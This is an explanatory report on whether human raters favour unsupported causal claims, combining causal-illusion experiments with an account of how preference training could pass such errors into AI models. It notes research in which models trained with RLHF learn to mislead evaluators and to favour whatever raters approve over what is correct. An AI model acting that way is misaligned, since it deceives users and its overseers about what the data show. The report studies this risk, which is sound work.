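# Do human raters reward causal explanations that the data do not support? Testing for the error and tracing it through preference-based training

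## The illusion of causality and training on human preferences

An illusion of causality is the belief that one thing causes another when the evidence does not support it. Psychologists usually study it by showing people patient records, in which some patients took a drug, and asking how well the drug worked. Developers train AI models partly on human judgements of which answer is better, a practice called preference-based training. Raters who see causes that the data do not support may reward answers that claim them, and a model trained on those ratings may learn to make such claims more often.

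Suppose a user uploads a clinic's records of 200 patients with the same illness and asks an AI model whether a new pill works. Of the 100 patients who took the pill, 80 recovered, and so did 80 of the 100 who did not take it. One AI answer cites the 80 recoveries as evidence that the pill helps and adds a plausible sentence about inflammation. The other answer is that the records do not show that it helps, because patients recovered just as often without it. A rater, a person who compares or scores AI answers, has to pick one of them.

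The answer in favour of the pill makes an unsupported causal claim, meaning a statement that A causes B which the evidence shown does not justify, whether or not it is true. The competing answer shows causal caution, which means declining to assert a cause and giving the specific reason. Software already shows unsupported causal claims to ordinary users. *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* (2020) describes Explain Data, a feature of the charting program Tableau that answers "why" questions about a user's data, and reports experiments on how plausible people find such answers. These are the closest human experiments to the rater's situation, though no participant was choosing answers to train a model.

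### Coincidence, correlation and cause

The clinic's records fit into a table with four cells, which psychologists label a to d.

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | a = 80 | b = 20 |
| Did not take the pill | c = 80 | d = 20 |

The standard measure of how far the outcome depends on the supposed cause is ΔP, the probability of the outcome when the cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent:

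ΔP = a/(a+b) − c/(c+d)

Here ΔP = 80/100 − 80/100 = 0. This is a null contingency, meaning that the outcome is equally likely with and without the supposed cause. The example comes from *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015), a review of two decades of experiments. The review reports that people shown a null contingency often still judge that the cause has some effect.

The pill is easy to credit because cell a holds 80 people who took it and got better. Matute and colleagues put the intuition behind homeopathy this way: "I take the pill. I happen to feel better. Therefore, it works." But the top row of the table cannot show by itself whether the pill works. With the same treated patients, ΔP would be 0.4 if only 40 of the untreated patients had recovered, and −0.15, a hint that the pill does harm, if 95 had.

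A ΔP of zero does not prove that the pill is useless, either. The doctors may have given it to the sickest patients, who would otherwise have done worse than the rest, so the equal recovery rates could hide a real benefit. The cautious answer needs to say only that the records do not support the claim that the pill works.

People often confuse the error of seeing a cause where there is no correlation with that of reading a real correlation as a cause. In the clinic's data, the rater only has to compare the two rows to find that there is nothing to explain. If 80 of the treated and 50 of the untreated patients had recovered instead, ΔP would be 0.3. A rater who compared the rows correctly would then find a substantial difference, but the claim that the pill works might still lack support.

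A confounder, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, can make the two move together. For example, younger patients might be more willing to try the pill and also more likely to recover. In reverse causation, the supposed outcome brings about the supposed cause. Patients who are already recovering may be the ones well enough to collect the pill. Chance can also produce a gap. Two groups of 100 patients with the same true recovery rate of 80 per cent will differ by six or more recoveries about a third of the time.

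The usual remedy is a randomised trial, which assigns the treatment by chance. The groups then differ systematically only in the treatment, so a difference in outcomes too large to attribute to chance is good evidence of an effect. Matute and colleagues treat a positive ΔP as a sign that the cause contributes to the outcome. That is reasonable in a laboratory task with invented patients who differ in no other way, but not with a clinic's existing records.

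The distinction matters for correcting raters, because teaching them about confounders does not help those who have not looked at the bottom row. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* (2025) reports that telling people about the random assignment did not reduce their causal illusions.

### How a rater's choice trains a model

The best-known form of preference-based training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes its main steps. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and raters pick the better answer in each pair. Comparison is popular because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

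The developers then train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, so that the answers raters chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The reward model is often a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. In the last step, the developers train the policy, the AI model that writes the answers, to write answers that the reward model scores higher. This step doesn't need raters, because the reward model does the scoring and can score far more answers than they could read.

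Liu and colleagues give an example of preference data from a public dataset called PRISM. Someone had asked who the president of South Africa is. One model gave only the name Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, "as of my last update", and advised checking recent sources, and the rater preferred that answer. So a rater can prefer an answer that contains a hedge, which is wording that expresses doubt or limits a claim. But the preferred answer was also longer and more up to date, and the dataset doesn't record which of these features led the rater to choose it. A recorded choice between the clinic's two answers would also leave out the reason.

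To turn choices into scores, most developers rely on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of answers A and B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 points to about 88 per cent. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If 70 per cent of raters pick the answer that credits the pill, its best-fitting score is about 0.85 points above the cautious answer's. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction.

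The formula assumes that every answer has a single hidden score and that a choice depends only on the difference between two scores. Real preferences sometimes violate this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people may prefer A to B, B to C and yet C to A when a different attribute dominates each comparison. Liu and colleagues note that the basic model also assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism. Some researchers relax this by giving each rater a reliability parameter, but a single number cannot represent a rater who judges prose well and statistics badly. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) finds that everyday practice makes a stronger assumption, that raters, framings and contexts are interchangeable, so one judgement per pair is enough.

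The reward model treats raters' mistakes as noise, which is a problem for causal claims when most raters make the same mistake. Random mistakes do limited damage. If four raters in ten choose between the clinic's answers by coin toss and the other six choose the cautious one, the cautious answer still wins 80 per cent of the choices on average and gets the higher score. But if seven in ten choose the answer that credits the pill, the reward model records the unsupported claim as the better answer, and collecting more ratings from similar people only makes that wrong estimate more precise.

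Some evidence suggests that errors in real preference data lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and directionally biased. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Raters' errors about causal claims may follow a different pattern, but the result makes it hard to assume that errors cancel out.

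*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgement, provide evidence about some fact, or have their own authority, as representatives of the public, over what a system should produce. This distinction helps answer the objection that preferences cannot be mistaken and that a model trained to please people should give them the answer they like. It is sensible to treat raters as authorities on the tone of an answer. But whether 80 recoveries with a pill and 80 without it support a claim about the pill is a matter of fact, so raters can at most provide evidence about it, and most of them can be wrong.

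### Who supplies the judgements

In 2026 the judgements come from paid raters, users and other AI models, in proportions that developers do not generally publish. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Some paid raters are specialists: PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, which place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI laboratories to teach and grade models. A doctor may well spot the missing comparison in the clinic's records sooner than a layperson, though Matute and colleagues cite cases of scientists who forget in daily life that quick intuition is a poor guide to causes.

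Users contribute in a more scattered way. On the website ChatbotArena, they type a prompt, compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) trained a reward model on such votes. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT and Codex among the data the company may use, subject to users' settings, and Anthropic (2026) lists user feedback and bug reports in its model reports. Neither source specifies how much of this data consists of preferences between answers.

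AI models also judge responses for training. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to construct training data, including "rankings of possible responses". Other developers reuse a reward model that someone else trained. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes its rewards from a public reward model and collects no new human labels. Any error in that reward model then passes to policies whose developers never worked with raters and could not find the error by inspecting their own data.

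### The three links

Raters' causal illusions can change what an AI model writes only if raters approve unsupported causal claims, the training reward then favors those claims, and the model learns to make them. Wen and colleagues distinguish what is correct, what human evaluators approve, and what the training reward favors. They argue that evaluators' weaknesses affect what they approve and, in turn, what the reward favors. No published study appears to have followed unsupported causal claims through all three steps, so the evidence has to be assembled one step at a time.

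The rater link holds if raters prefer the unsupported claim to causal caution when comparing answers like those in the clinic example. Research on null contingencies makes this preference plausible but doesn't establish it, because participants in that research judge a drug from a series of cases, whereas raters compare two written answers. Raters could also have this preference without any illusion of causality. A rater could notice that patients did equally well with and without the drug and still choose the firmer answer because it seems more helpful.

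The reward-model link holds if the reward model learns raters' preference for unsupported causal explanations and applies it to new data. The link could fail even if raters are badly mistaken. For instance, if the longer answer usually wins in the training pairs, the reward model might learn to favour length, and it would then score a long, careful refusal to name a cause quite highly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how a systematic shift in raters' preferences can enter the learned reward and change a policy's answers. It concerns warmth and validation, and it presents the effect as a hypothesis to test.

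The policy link holds if the policy makes more unsupported causal claims after training against that reward than before. Developers normally restrain this training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number τ sets the penalty's strength. In the ideal solution that Liu and colleagues give, training multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by exp((r_A − r_B)/τ). If a policy at first gives the two clinic answers equally often, and the reward model is fitted to raters of whom 70 per cent preferred the unsupported one, then with τ at 1 the policy ends up giving the unsupported answer 70 per cent of the time, the same share as among the raters. With τ at 0.5 the share is 84 per cent, and at 0.1 it is above 99.9 per cent.

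Actual training only approximates this solution, but the arithmetic shows how a moderate preference among raters could become a nearly fixed tendency in a model. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. This method still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula and its assumptions about raters.

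## When people see a cause that the data do not show

The claim that raters reward unsupported causal explanations depends on people sometimes seeing a relationship between two events when the data show none. Psychologists have studied this error since the 1960s, mostly with variants of a single task.

### The patient-records task

The participant plays a doctor who has to find out whether a new drug works against an invented disease. Patient records appear one at a time, each showing whether the patient received the drug or nothing, and then whether the patient recovered. In many versions, the participant guesses the outcome before seeing it, which helps to hold attention. Matute and colleagues give 40 to 50 patients as standard, with a range of 20 to 100. After the last patient, the participant rates the drug's effectiveness from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective).

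The participant never sees the totals for the four cells, as a reader of the clinic's table does, and has to keep count from memory. Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2021), in *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality*, called their drug Batatrim and asked participants not to take notes. In every block of nine patients, four of the six who took Batatrim recovered, as did two of the three who did not, so ΔP was 0. The 100 participants gave Batatrim an average rating of 43, and only 10 recognised that it had no effect on recovery.

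The participant only watches in the passive version of the task, but decides whether each patient gets the drug in the active version. In both versions, the researchers set the recoveries so that the drug makes no difference. They can also give the records to a language model as text.

### What makes the illusion stronger

People rate a causal connection as stronger when the outcome is frequent, which psychologists call the outcome-density effect. *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* describes an early experiment in which people had 40 chances to press a button. In some conditions, a light came on just as often whether or not they pressed it. People still saw a stronger connection when the light came on often than when it came on rarely. According to *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory*, researchers have since repeated the result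 in a wide variety of tasks.

Even young children show the effect. Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2017), in *Causal illusions in children when the outcome is frequent*, asked 28 children aged 7 and 8 to judge a planting contest between two farmers. Plants grew often for one farmer and rarely for the other, but in both cases they grew equally often whether or not the farmer had planted. The children saw a stronger link between planting and growth for the farmer whose plants grew often. Matute and colleagues suggest that the same effect helps to sell treatments for conditions that tend to clear up by themselves. Their example is back pain, for which alternative practitioners provide 40 per cent of primary care in the United States.

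People also give an ineffective drug higher causal ratings when more of the patients they see have taken it. *How do Participants Interpret Trials from Individual Cells* (Lovibond, Chow and Lee, 2023) reports an experiment in which every participant saw records of 64 patients, and 75 per cent of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug. In one group's records 48 patients had taken the drug, and in the other's 32 had. Participants rated the drug from −100 (strongly prevented recovery) to 100 (strongly caused it). Averaging the subgroup results gives a rating of about 37 for the group that saw 48 treated patients and 22 for the group that saw 32.

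The illusion is strongest when cause and outcome are both frequent. Matute and colleagues describe an experiment in which the cause and the outcome each occurred either 80 or 20 per cent of the time, with ΔP at 0 in all four combinations. Ratings were highest when both were at 80 per cent. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, used a light and an electric shock instead of a drug and a recovery. Their results fit the same pattern, although the two frequencies come from separate experiments. In every row below, ΔP is 0 and the rating scale runs from −100 to 100.

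| Cause present | Outcome present | Cells a, b, c, d in every 16 cases | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 9, 3, 3, 1 | 39 (Ng and colleagues), 37 (Lovibond and colleagues) |
| 50% | 75% | 6, 2, 6, 2 | 22 (Lovibond and colleagues) |
| 50% | 50% | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 17 (Ng and colleagues) |

The averages vary a good deal between experiments. Two groups in another experiment by Lovibond and colleagues had averages of only 24 and 30 with the same frequencies as in the top row.

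Choosing when to apply the cause also strengthens the illusion, apparently because people who want an outcome apply the cause often. Matute and colleagues report an experiment in which participants chose when to give the drug, which always had side effects for one group's patients and never for the other's. Participants whose patients had no side effects gave the drug more often and formed a stronger illusion that it worked. In another experiment, each participant who chose had a partner who only watched the same sequence of treatments and recoveries, and the two groups gave similar ratings. The researchers then gave some participants a small supply of the drug and others a large one. How often the drug was given affected the ratings more than whether the participant chose or watched.

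Passive observers are also prone to the illusion of causality when the records they see come from people who used a treatment freely. This matters for raters, who do not give treatments themselves. In the laboratory, the remedy was to have participants withhold the treatment about half the time so that they could compare outcomes with and without it. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* indicates in its title that teaching can also help.

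People who make decisions hastily are more susceptible to seeing a cause that the data do not show. The participants who judged Batatrim could stop after any block of nine patients or ask for more, up to 90. Of the 100, 46 stopped after nine patients, 48 after 18 and only six after 27. The participants then drew beads from a box until they felt ready to say whether it held mostly red or mostly blue ones. People who drew fewer beads gave the drug higher ratings (r = −0.28), and the correlation was similar in a second study of 61 students (r = −0.33). These modest correlations account for roughly a tenth of the variation in ratings. How many patient records people chose to view did not explain the link, so the experiment gives no reason to think that making hasty people read more would prevent the error.

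A conclusion that suits one's politics can also strengthen the illusion. Blanco, Gómez-Fortes and Matute (2018), in *Causal Illusions in the Service of Political Attitudes*, asked 88 people in Spain and 195 in the UK to play a journalist investigating whether a government's actions changed a set of success indicators. Each participant read 40 records about a left-wing government and 40 about a right-wing one. In each set, the government acted in 20 cases and did nothing in 20, and the indicators changed in 16 of the 20 cases whether or not it acted. The indicators improved for about half of the participants and worsened for the rest.

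Among the British participants who saw improvements, those near the left end of the political scale rated the left-wing government's influence about 12 points higher than the right-wing government's, while those near the right end rated the right-wing government's influence about 28 points higher. In the smaller Spanish sample, only left-wing participants showed a clear preference. In both countries, when the indicators got worse, political orientation did not reliably affect which government people held responsible. Average ratings were between 51 and 70 in every condition, so most people had the illusion regardless of their politics, though politics affected its size.

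### Why frequency matters

The Rescorla–Wagner model, which comes from research on animal learning, offers one explanation. In the model, each event that might predict the outcome has an associative strength, and after every case the strengths change in proportion to the error in the prediction. The drug competes with the context, which is everything else about the situation and is present for every patient. With the learning rates from a simulation by Matute and colleagues, the first treated patient who recovers raises the drug's strength from 0 to 0.24 and the context's from 0 to 0.08. Untreated patients who recover strengthen only the context. Once the context alone predicts the recoveries, the drug's strength falls back towards zero. The model therefore produces a temporary illusion, which lasts longest when the cause and the outcome are both frequent.

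Seeing more data may not correct a causal illusion. Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, gave one group 48 cases and another 288, and found moderate evidence that the extra cases made no difference. People may vary, however. In a re-analysis of existing data, García-Arch, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025), in *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions*, identified one group whose illusions shrank with repeated exposure to data showing no causal link and another whose illusions stayed stable.

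A different family of explanations holds that people give the four cells unequal weight, with the most going to cell a, where cause and outcome coincide. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues express this as a weighted version of ΔP:

weighted ΔP = w_a·a/(w_a·a + w_b·b) − w_c·c/(w_c·c + w_d·d)

In the records where 75 per cent of patients took the drug and 75 per cent recovered, doubling the weight of cell a and leaving the other weights at 1 changes ΔP from 0 to 18/21 − 3/4, or about 0.11. Unequal weights can therefore produce an illusion. But because the formula uses proportions, the same weights still give 0.11 when only half of the patients took the drug. If the recovery rate drops to 25 per cent, the result rises to 0.15, although the experiments found weaker illusions when the outcome was rare. With these weights, the formula explains why ratings exceed zero but not why they depend on how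 common the cause and the outcome are.

Cruder rules fit the average ratings better. *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions* (Barreiro, Del Carpio and colleagues, 2025) lists several that psychologists have proposed. People who look only at cell a would count 9, 6 and 4 cases in the three rows of the table above, and people who subtract b from a would get 6, 4 and 0. Both rules rank the rows in the same order as the average ratings. When Barreiro and colleagues asked participants to explain their judgements, those with stronger illusions described less sophisticated strategies.

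Poor memory for the untreated cases is probably part of the problem, but it can't be all of it. After rating the light, participants in the experiments by Ng and colleagues estimated how many shocks would occur in 100 cases with the light on and in 100 with it off. When light and shock were both frequent, they estimated about 72 and 45, but the true figure was 75 for both. When both occurred half the time, they estimated 53 and 47, close to the correct 50 and 50, yet they had still rated the light as a cause of the shocks. Some people seem to learn both rates fairly well but fail to conclude that the light makes no difference.

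People may also start out expecting a cause. In *Assessing Distributions of Causal Beliefs in the Illusory Causation Task*, Lee, Chow and colleagues (2023) asked participants to distribute 20 balls over five options, from "strongly prevents" through "has no effect" to "strongly causes", before showing them any cases. Participants put most of the balls on the two causal options. Lee and colleagues suggest that someone who starts with the hypothesis that a drug works will look mainly at the treated patients, and will turn to the untreated ones only after giving up that hypothesis.

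The remaining explanation separates discrimination, which is how well someone tells supported causal claims from unsupported ones, from response bias, which is a readiness to accept causal claims whatever the evidence. A single rating mixes the two. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2024), in *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, review earlier experiments in which a more frequent outcome made people readier to report a cause but no worse at telling real relationships from absent ones. Larger rewards for correctly reporting a cause also made people report causes more often. In their own experiment, 371 students clicked on a circle and then said whether their click had caused a gain, a loss or no change in points. They were right about 80 per cent of the time, and their errors were biased towards saying that their click was the cause, most of all after a gain.

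If the same holds for raters, a data set with many good outcomes may lead them to accept more causal claims of every kind, including correct ones. Their approval of an unsupported claim would then be weak evidence that they cannot recognise a supported one.

### Whether the ratings are errors

Some psychologists doubt that these ratings are mistakes, or think that the mistakes are smaller than they look, partly because of the rating scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, the correct answer for a null contingency is 0, the lowest possible rating, so errors can only raise the average. Participants who answered at random would average 50, which would look like a strong illusion, whereas on a scale from −100 to 100 they would average 0, the correct answer.

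Ng and colleagues measured the difference by showing two groups the same cases and giving each group a different scale. With light and shock both present in 75 per cent of cases, the average rating was 57 on the one-way scale and 39 on the two-way scale. With both at 50 per cent, the averages were 43 and 17. So the two-way scale reduced the apparent illusion by about 30 per cent in one experiment and 60 per cent in the other, but both two-way averages were still clearly above zero. The average of 43 for Batatrim and the ratings above 50 for the two governments come from one-way scales, so they probably overstate how firmly people believed in those causes.

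A more serious objection is that a ΔP of 0 in a few dozen cases does not establish that the true effect is zero. In the political experiments, the indicators changed in 16 of 20 cases with government action and in 16 of 20 without it. A standard 95 per cent interval for the true difference runs from about −25 to +25 percentage points, so the records are as compatible with a sizeable harm as with a sizeable benefit. That uncertainty alone gives no reason to rate the cause above zero on a scale that allows both negative and positive ratings.

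Prior knowledge and uncertainty can justify a positive rating even when the data show no effect. Suppose someone expects a new drug to raise the recovery rate by 20 points, give or take 20, because companies rarely choose drugs to test at random. They then see 48 patients, 36 of whom took the drug, and 75 per cent recovered whether or not they took it. Under the usual rules for combining a prior estimate with data, their best estimate falls to about 7 points. After 288 patients in the same proportions, it would be about 2 points. A positive rating after 48 patients can therefore be reasonable, but it should fall as the null data accumulate, and it did not in the experiment by Barberia and colleagues.

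Participants did better in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. After seeing 48 cases in which the cause and outcome were unrelated and each was present half the time, people moved most of their belief to "has no effect". In the experiment about a chemical and cell growth, participants who had stated their expectations beforehand no longer rated the chemical as a cause. Those who had not still showed an illusion, as did both groups in a second experiment about a drug. Even at the end, most people spread their belief over several options, so an average rating above zero may partly reflect doubt.

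Lovibond and colleagues question whether ΔP is the right standard. It measures the drug's effect only if whatever cured the untreated patients was also at work in the treated ones, and participants do not always assume this. Asked why some untreated patients got better, they mentioned strong immune systems or spontaneous recovery. They were then asked why the treated patients got better. When 75 per cent of patients had taken the drug, participants who credited mainly the drug gave it an average rating of 52, while those who gave the same reason as for the untreated patients gave it 13. When half had taken it, the averages were 40 and 0. *Illusory or normative?*, a later paper on three experiments, adds that people thought the hidden causes were less likely to be present in treated patients. On that assumption, the drug might have cured some of them, so a high rating would not be a reasoning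 error.

Random assignment should remove this excuse, but telling people about it did not help. In the first experiment in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, 260 people saw 48 patients, and half of them watched a coin toss decide each patient's treatment. They rated the drug at 54.5 on average, against 52.5 for people who heard nothing about a coin. In a second experiment, participants also had to answer a question about the purpose of random assignment before they could start, and the corresponding averages were 50.5 and 48.0. People may have understood the principle but not applied it. They may also have invented hidden causes afterwards to justify a belief they already held, since explanations and ratings are only correlated.

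Researchers usually answer all of these objections by comparing groups that share the same ΔP. Random answers on a one-way scale inflate the average by the same amount whether the outcome is common or rare, so they cannot explain why ratings rise with the outcome's frequency. The children who judged the two farmers did not use a number scale that starts at zero, so this inflation cannot explain their judgments either.

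Even so, a difference between people's judgments of common and rare outcomes is not conclusive evidence of error. If 75 per cent of patients recover anyway, only the other quarter could have benefited from the drug, so the records give less information about how many of the patients who needed help it would cure. A careful person who expected the drug to work would have reason to keep more of that expectation than if recovery had been rare. It is harder to defend the cause-density effect, in which people judge the drug more effective when more patients took it. For a given recovery rate, records in which 75 per cent of patients took the drug are about as informative as records in which 25 per cent did, because in each case one group is large and the other small. The political results are weaker evidence of error, because a participant who already trusts one party may be combining that trust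 with ambiguous data.

Much of this dispute does not matter for judging AI answers, because it concerns whether a person may privately believe that the drug probably does something. Support for an answer's causal claim has to come from the records, which do not include a participant's hunches about hidden causes or promising drugs. Someone could reasonably give the drug a rating of 10 and still be wrong to approve an answer that cites those records as proof that it works.

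### From patient records to AI answers

Raters usually read a finished explanation, perhaps with a table or summary of the data, and seldom see cases one at a time. Barreiro and colleagues tested whether the format matters by showing 256 people the same 32 patients in four ways. Of these patients, 75 per cent had taken the substance, and 75 per cent recovered whether or not they had taken it (ΔP = 0). On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 59 when the patients appeared one by one, 54 for a table that gave the four totals as numbers, 45 for a table with a small face for each patient, and 40 for a frequency tree, which splits the patients into treated and untreated and then splits each group by outcome.

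Prior knowledge or a small sample can't easily explain these differences, because everyone had the same information. The differences also suggest that raters who see an ordinary table of numbers will not be much less likely to see a false cause than people who rely on memory. The tree makes the two recovery rates easier to compare, and people who saw it used an advanced strategy more often.

An AI answer may give a rater less information than a table. The answer that credits the clinic's pill cites only the 80 patients who took it and recovered, which is cell a. Matute and colleagues observe that advertisements for miracle products also report the customers who improved but never the people who improved without the product. A rater who reads only the AI's answer has no data on untreated patients to compare, even if they are willing to make the comparison.

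The experiments are most useful for identifying data sets that raters are likely to misjudge. The clinic's records already carry some risk, because 80 per cent of patients recover. The risk would be higher if 160 of the 200 patients had taken the pill, because at the same recovery rate cell a would grow from 80 to 128 while ΔP stayed at 0. A company's records of a popular new sales method in a good year would show the same pattern, and so would a city's figures after a policy that the rater supports. According to Gomes-Ng and colleagues, however, people form weaker illusions if they have first learned that the outcome is common anyway, so a rater who knows that most patients with the illness recover may be less likely to credit the pill.

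None of these experiments asked people to choose between two written answers, so their ratings cannot be converted into error rates for raters. An average of 40 could mean that everyone thinks the drug works a little, or that some people are convinced and the rest see no effect. Barreiro and colleagues found signs of such a split with the icons and the tree: some participants recognised the null contingency, but many others still gave high ratings. The difference matters for training because people with a faint belief in the drug might still prefer a cautious answer when they see it next to a confident one, whereas a convinced majority would train the reward model to favour the claim that the drug works.

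## How readers judge causal claims written for them

Participants in the patient-records experiments had to work out whether a drug helped. A rater only has to accept or reject a cause that the AI's answer already names. Experiments in which people read charts, news or AI output are closer to the rater's task. Most of these experiments use data that do contain a correlation, and the typical error is to mistake it for causation.

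### Agreeing with a cause that someone else has named

People agree with causal claims far more readily than they make them. For *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues recruited 136 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them survey-style data on four subjects: smoking and lung cancer, breakfast and school grades, spending on sports events and fitness, and use of the Internet Explorer browser and homicide. All four data sets were the same 100 random points, with a correlation of 0.6, and only the labels differed. Each participant saw one subject as a bar chart, one as a line chart, one as a scatter plot and one as a short text. The text gave the same two averages as the bar chart, for example a grade average of about 3.5 for students who often ate breakfast and 3.0 for the rest.

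Participants first wrote down what they concluded. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with a statement of the correlation and with a causal statement, for example that students would get higher grades if they ate breakfast more often.

| Format | Wrote a causal conclusion | Average agreement with the causal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 39% | 71 |
| Bar chart | 34% | 77 |
| Scatter plot | 21% | 67 |
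| Line chart | 18% | 68 |

Of the people shown line charts, only 18 per cent wrote a causal conclusion of their own, yet average agreement with the causal statement was 68. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because someone can have a cause in mind without writing it down, and everyone rated the correlational statement just before the causal one, which may have influenced the second rating. But the gap is wide, so asking raters to explain data in their own words would probably underestimate how many causal answers they approve.

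The written conclusions also show that people can reject a causal claim without understanding what is wrong with it. Some participants assumed that a chart was meant to show a cause, found the idea absurd and refused to conclude anything. One participant mentioned that correlation is not causation, but then wrote that the two variables were uncorrelated, although the chart showed a clear correlation. Between 24 and 31 per cent of participants, depending on the format, mentioned a third variable, but not always as a confounder. One suggested that Internet Explorer makes people angry and that anger leads to homicide, which makes anger a step in the causal chain.

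The subject of a causal statement affected agreement much more than the format did. Xiong and colleagues had asked 21 other people how plausible each statement was. Plausibility had a large effect on agreement (partial η², a measure of explained variation, was 0.27), while format had a small one (0.03). An AI answer may gain a few points of agreement by describing data in words instead of showing a scatter plot, but it gains far more from a believable subject.

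### Grouped data look more causal

In two further experiments, Xiong and colleagues removed the topic by labelling the variables with letters such as B and G. In one, 129 people saw averages for 2, 8 or 16 groups, drawn as bars, lines or dots. In the other, new participants saw the separate values of 16 individuals. The table gives average agreement across the three chart types.

| Data shown as | Causal statement | Correlation statement |
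|---|---|---|
| 2 groups | 85 | 92 |
| 8 groups | 83 | 92 |
| 16 groups | 64 | 70 |
| 16 individuals | 50 | 55 |

People rated the relationship as more causal when the chart had fewer groups, but they also rated the correlation as stronger. A likely explanation is that averaging hides the scatter, which makes the correlation look stronger, and that people then rate causation only slightly lower than correlation. The display of individual values was also unfamiliar, which may have lowered both ratings in the last row.

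Chart type had a smaller effect, which differed from the one the first experiment suggested. For grouped charts, the average causal rating was 79 for dots, 78 for lines and 74 for bars. For individual values, the averages were 55, 52 and 43. Bars had the lowest average both times, so they do not look especially causal in themselves. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a chart with exactly two bars is a special case because it reminds people of a controlled experiment. Two participants in the first study did write about "experiments", although the instructions described the data as survey results.

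### When software supplies the cause

*Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* describes people reading a system's answers to "why" questions, a situation more like a rater's. The researchers collected 258 facts about each US state, found 1,522 pairs with a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7, and selected 90 causal claims based on such pairs. One hundred people then judged whether the claims were reasonable. For the main study, the researchers kept the three claims that people most agreed were reasonable, the three they most agreed were unreasonable, and three that divided them. One claim judged reasonable was that low employment may lead to high poverty, and one judged unreasonable was that few deaths in car crashes may lead to high maths scores.

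Two hundred new participants read all nine claims as answers and rated each from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). One group of 50 saw only the claims. A second group also saw a scatter plot of the correlation, and a third saw the plot and a sentence describing it. The fourth saw the plot, the sentence and a warning that the plot showed only a correlation and that correlation is not causation.

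| Shown with the claim | Reasonable claims | Hard-to-tell claims | Unreasonable claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.95 | 0.04 | −1.44 |
| Plot | 2.04 | 0.87 | −0.47 |
| Plot and description | 2.13 | 1.20 | −0.26 |
| Plot, description and warning | 1.65 | 0.62 | −0.55 |

Readers tended to reject the absurd claims, but the plot reduced their disagreement by about two thirds. Some shift is justified, since a strong correlation does make a causal link a little more likely than it would be with no information. The ratings cannot show how large the shift should have been, but they do show that displaying correct data can make a poor claim more acceptable. A developer who adds charts to a model's answers to be open could have this effect on raters.

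The warning lowered average agreement with the reasonable claims from 2.13 to 1.65, its only statistically reliable effect. Agreement also fell by 0.58 points for the hard-to-tell claims and 0.29 for the unreasonable ones, but opinions about those claims varied more, so groups of 50 could have missed a real effect. The warning may have lowered agreement with every causal claim, or only with the reasonable ones. Either way, it did not help people tell the claims apart. The gap in agreement between reasonable and unreasonable claims was 3.39 points for bare claims, 2.39 with the plot and description, and 2.20 once the warning was added.

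"Reasonable" in this study means plausible to readers. A correlation between states cannot by itself establish any of the nine claims, so all of them are unsupported causal claims in the sense used here, including those that readers approved of most. In a second study with another 200 people, all nine of the system's answers were reasonable, and neither the plot nor the warning had a detectable effect. Average trust in the system, on a scale from −3 to 3, was 1.70, up from 0.71 in the first study, and 35 people noticed a flaw in its reasoning, down from 97.

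But the system still inferred causes from correlations, so its reasoning was no better. In the first study, 97 people had noticed a flaw. Of these, 70 per cent complained that some answers made no sense, and only about 15 people said that the system confused correlation with causation. Most readers judged the conclusions and paid little attention to how the system reached them. If raters do the same, they will rarely object to a model that makes only believable causal claims, however weak its data.

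There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The researchers excluded 123 people from the first study for failing comprehension checks or giving meaningless answers, which suggests that the participant pool was careless. The warning always appeared with a plot and a description, so its effect on a claim shown without them is unknown. Participants also read prepared answers rather than asking their own questions.

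### What people already believe

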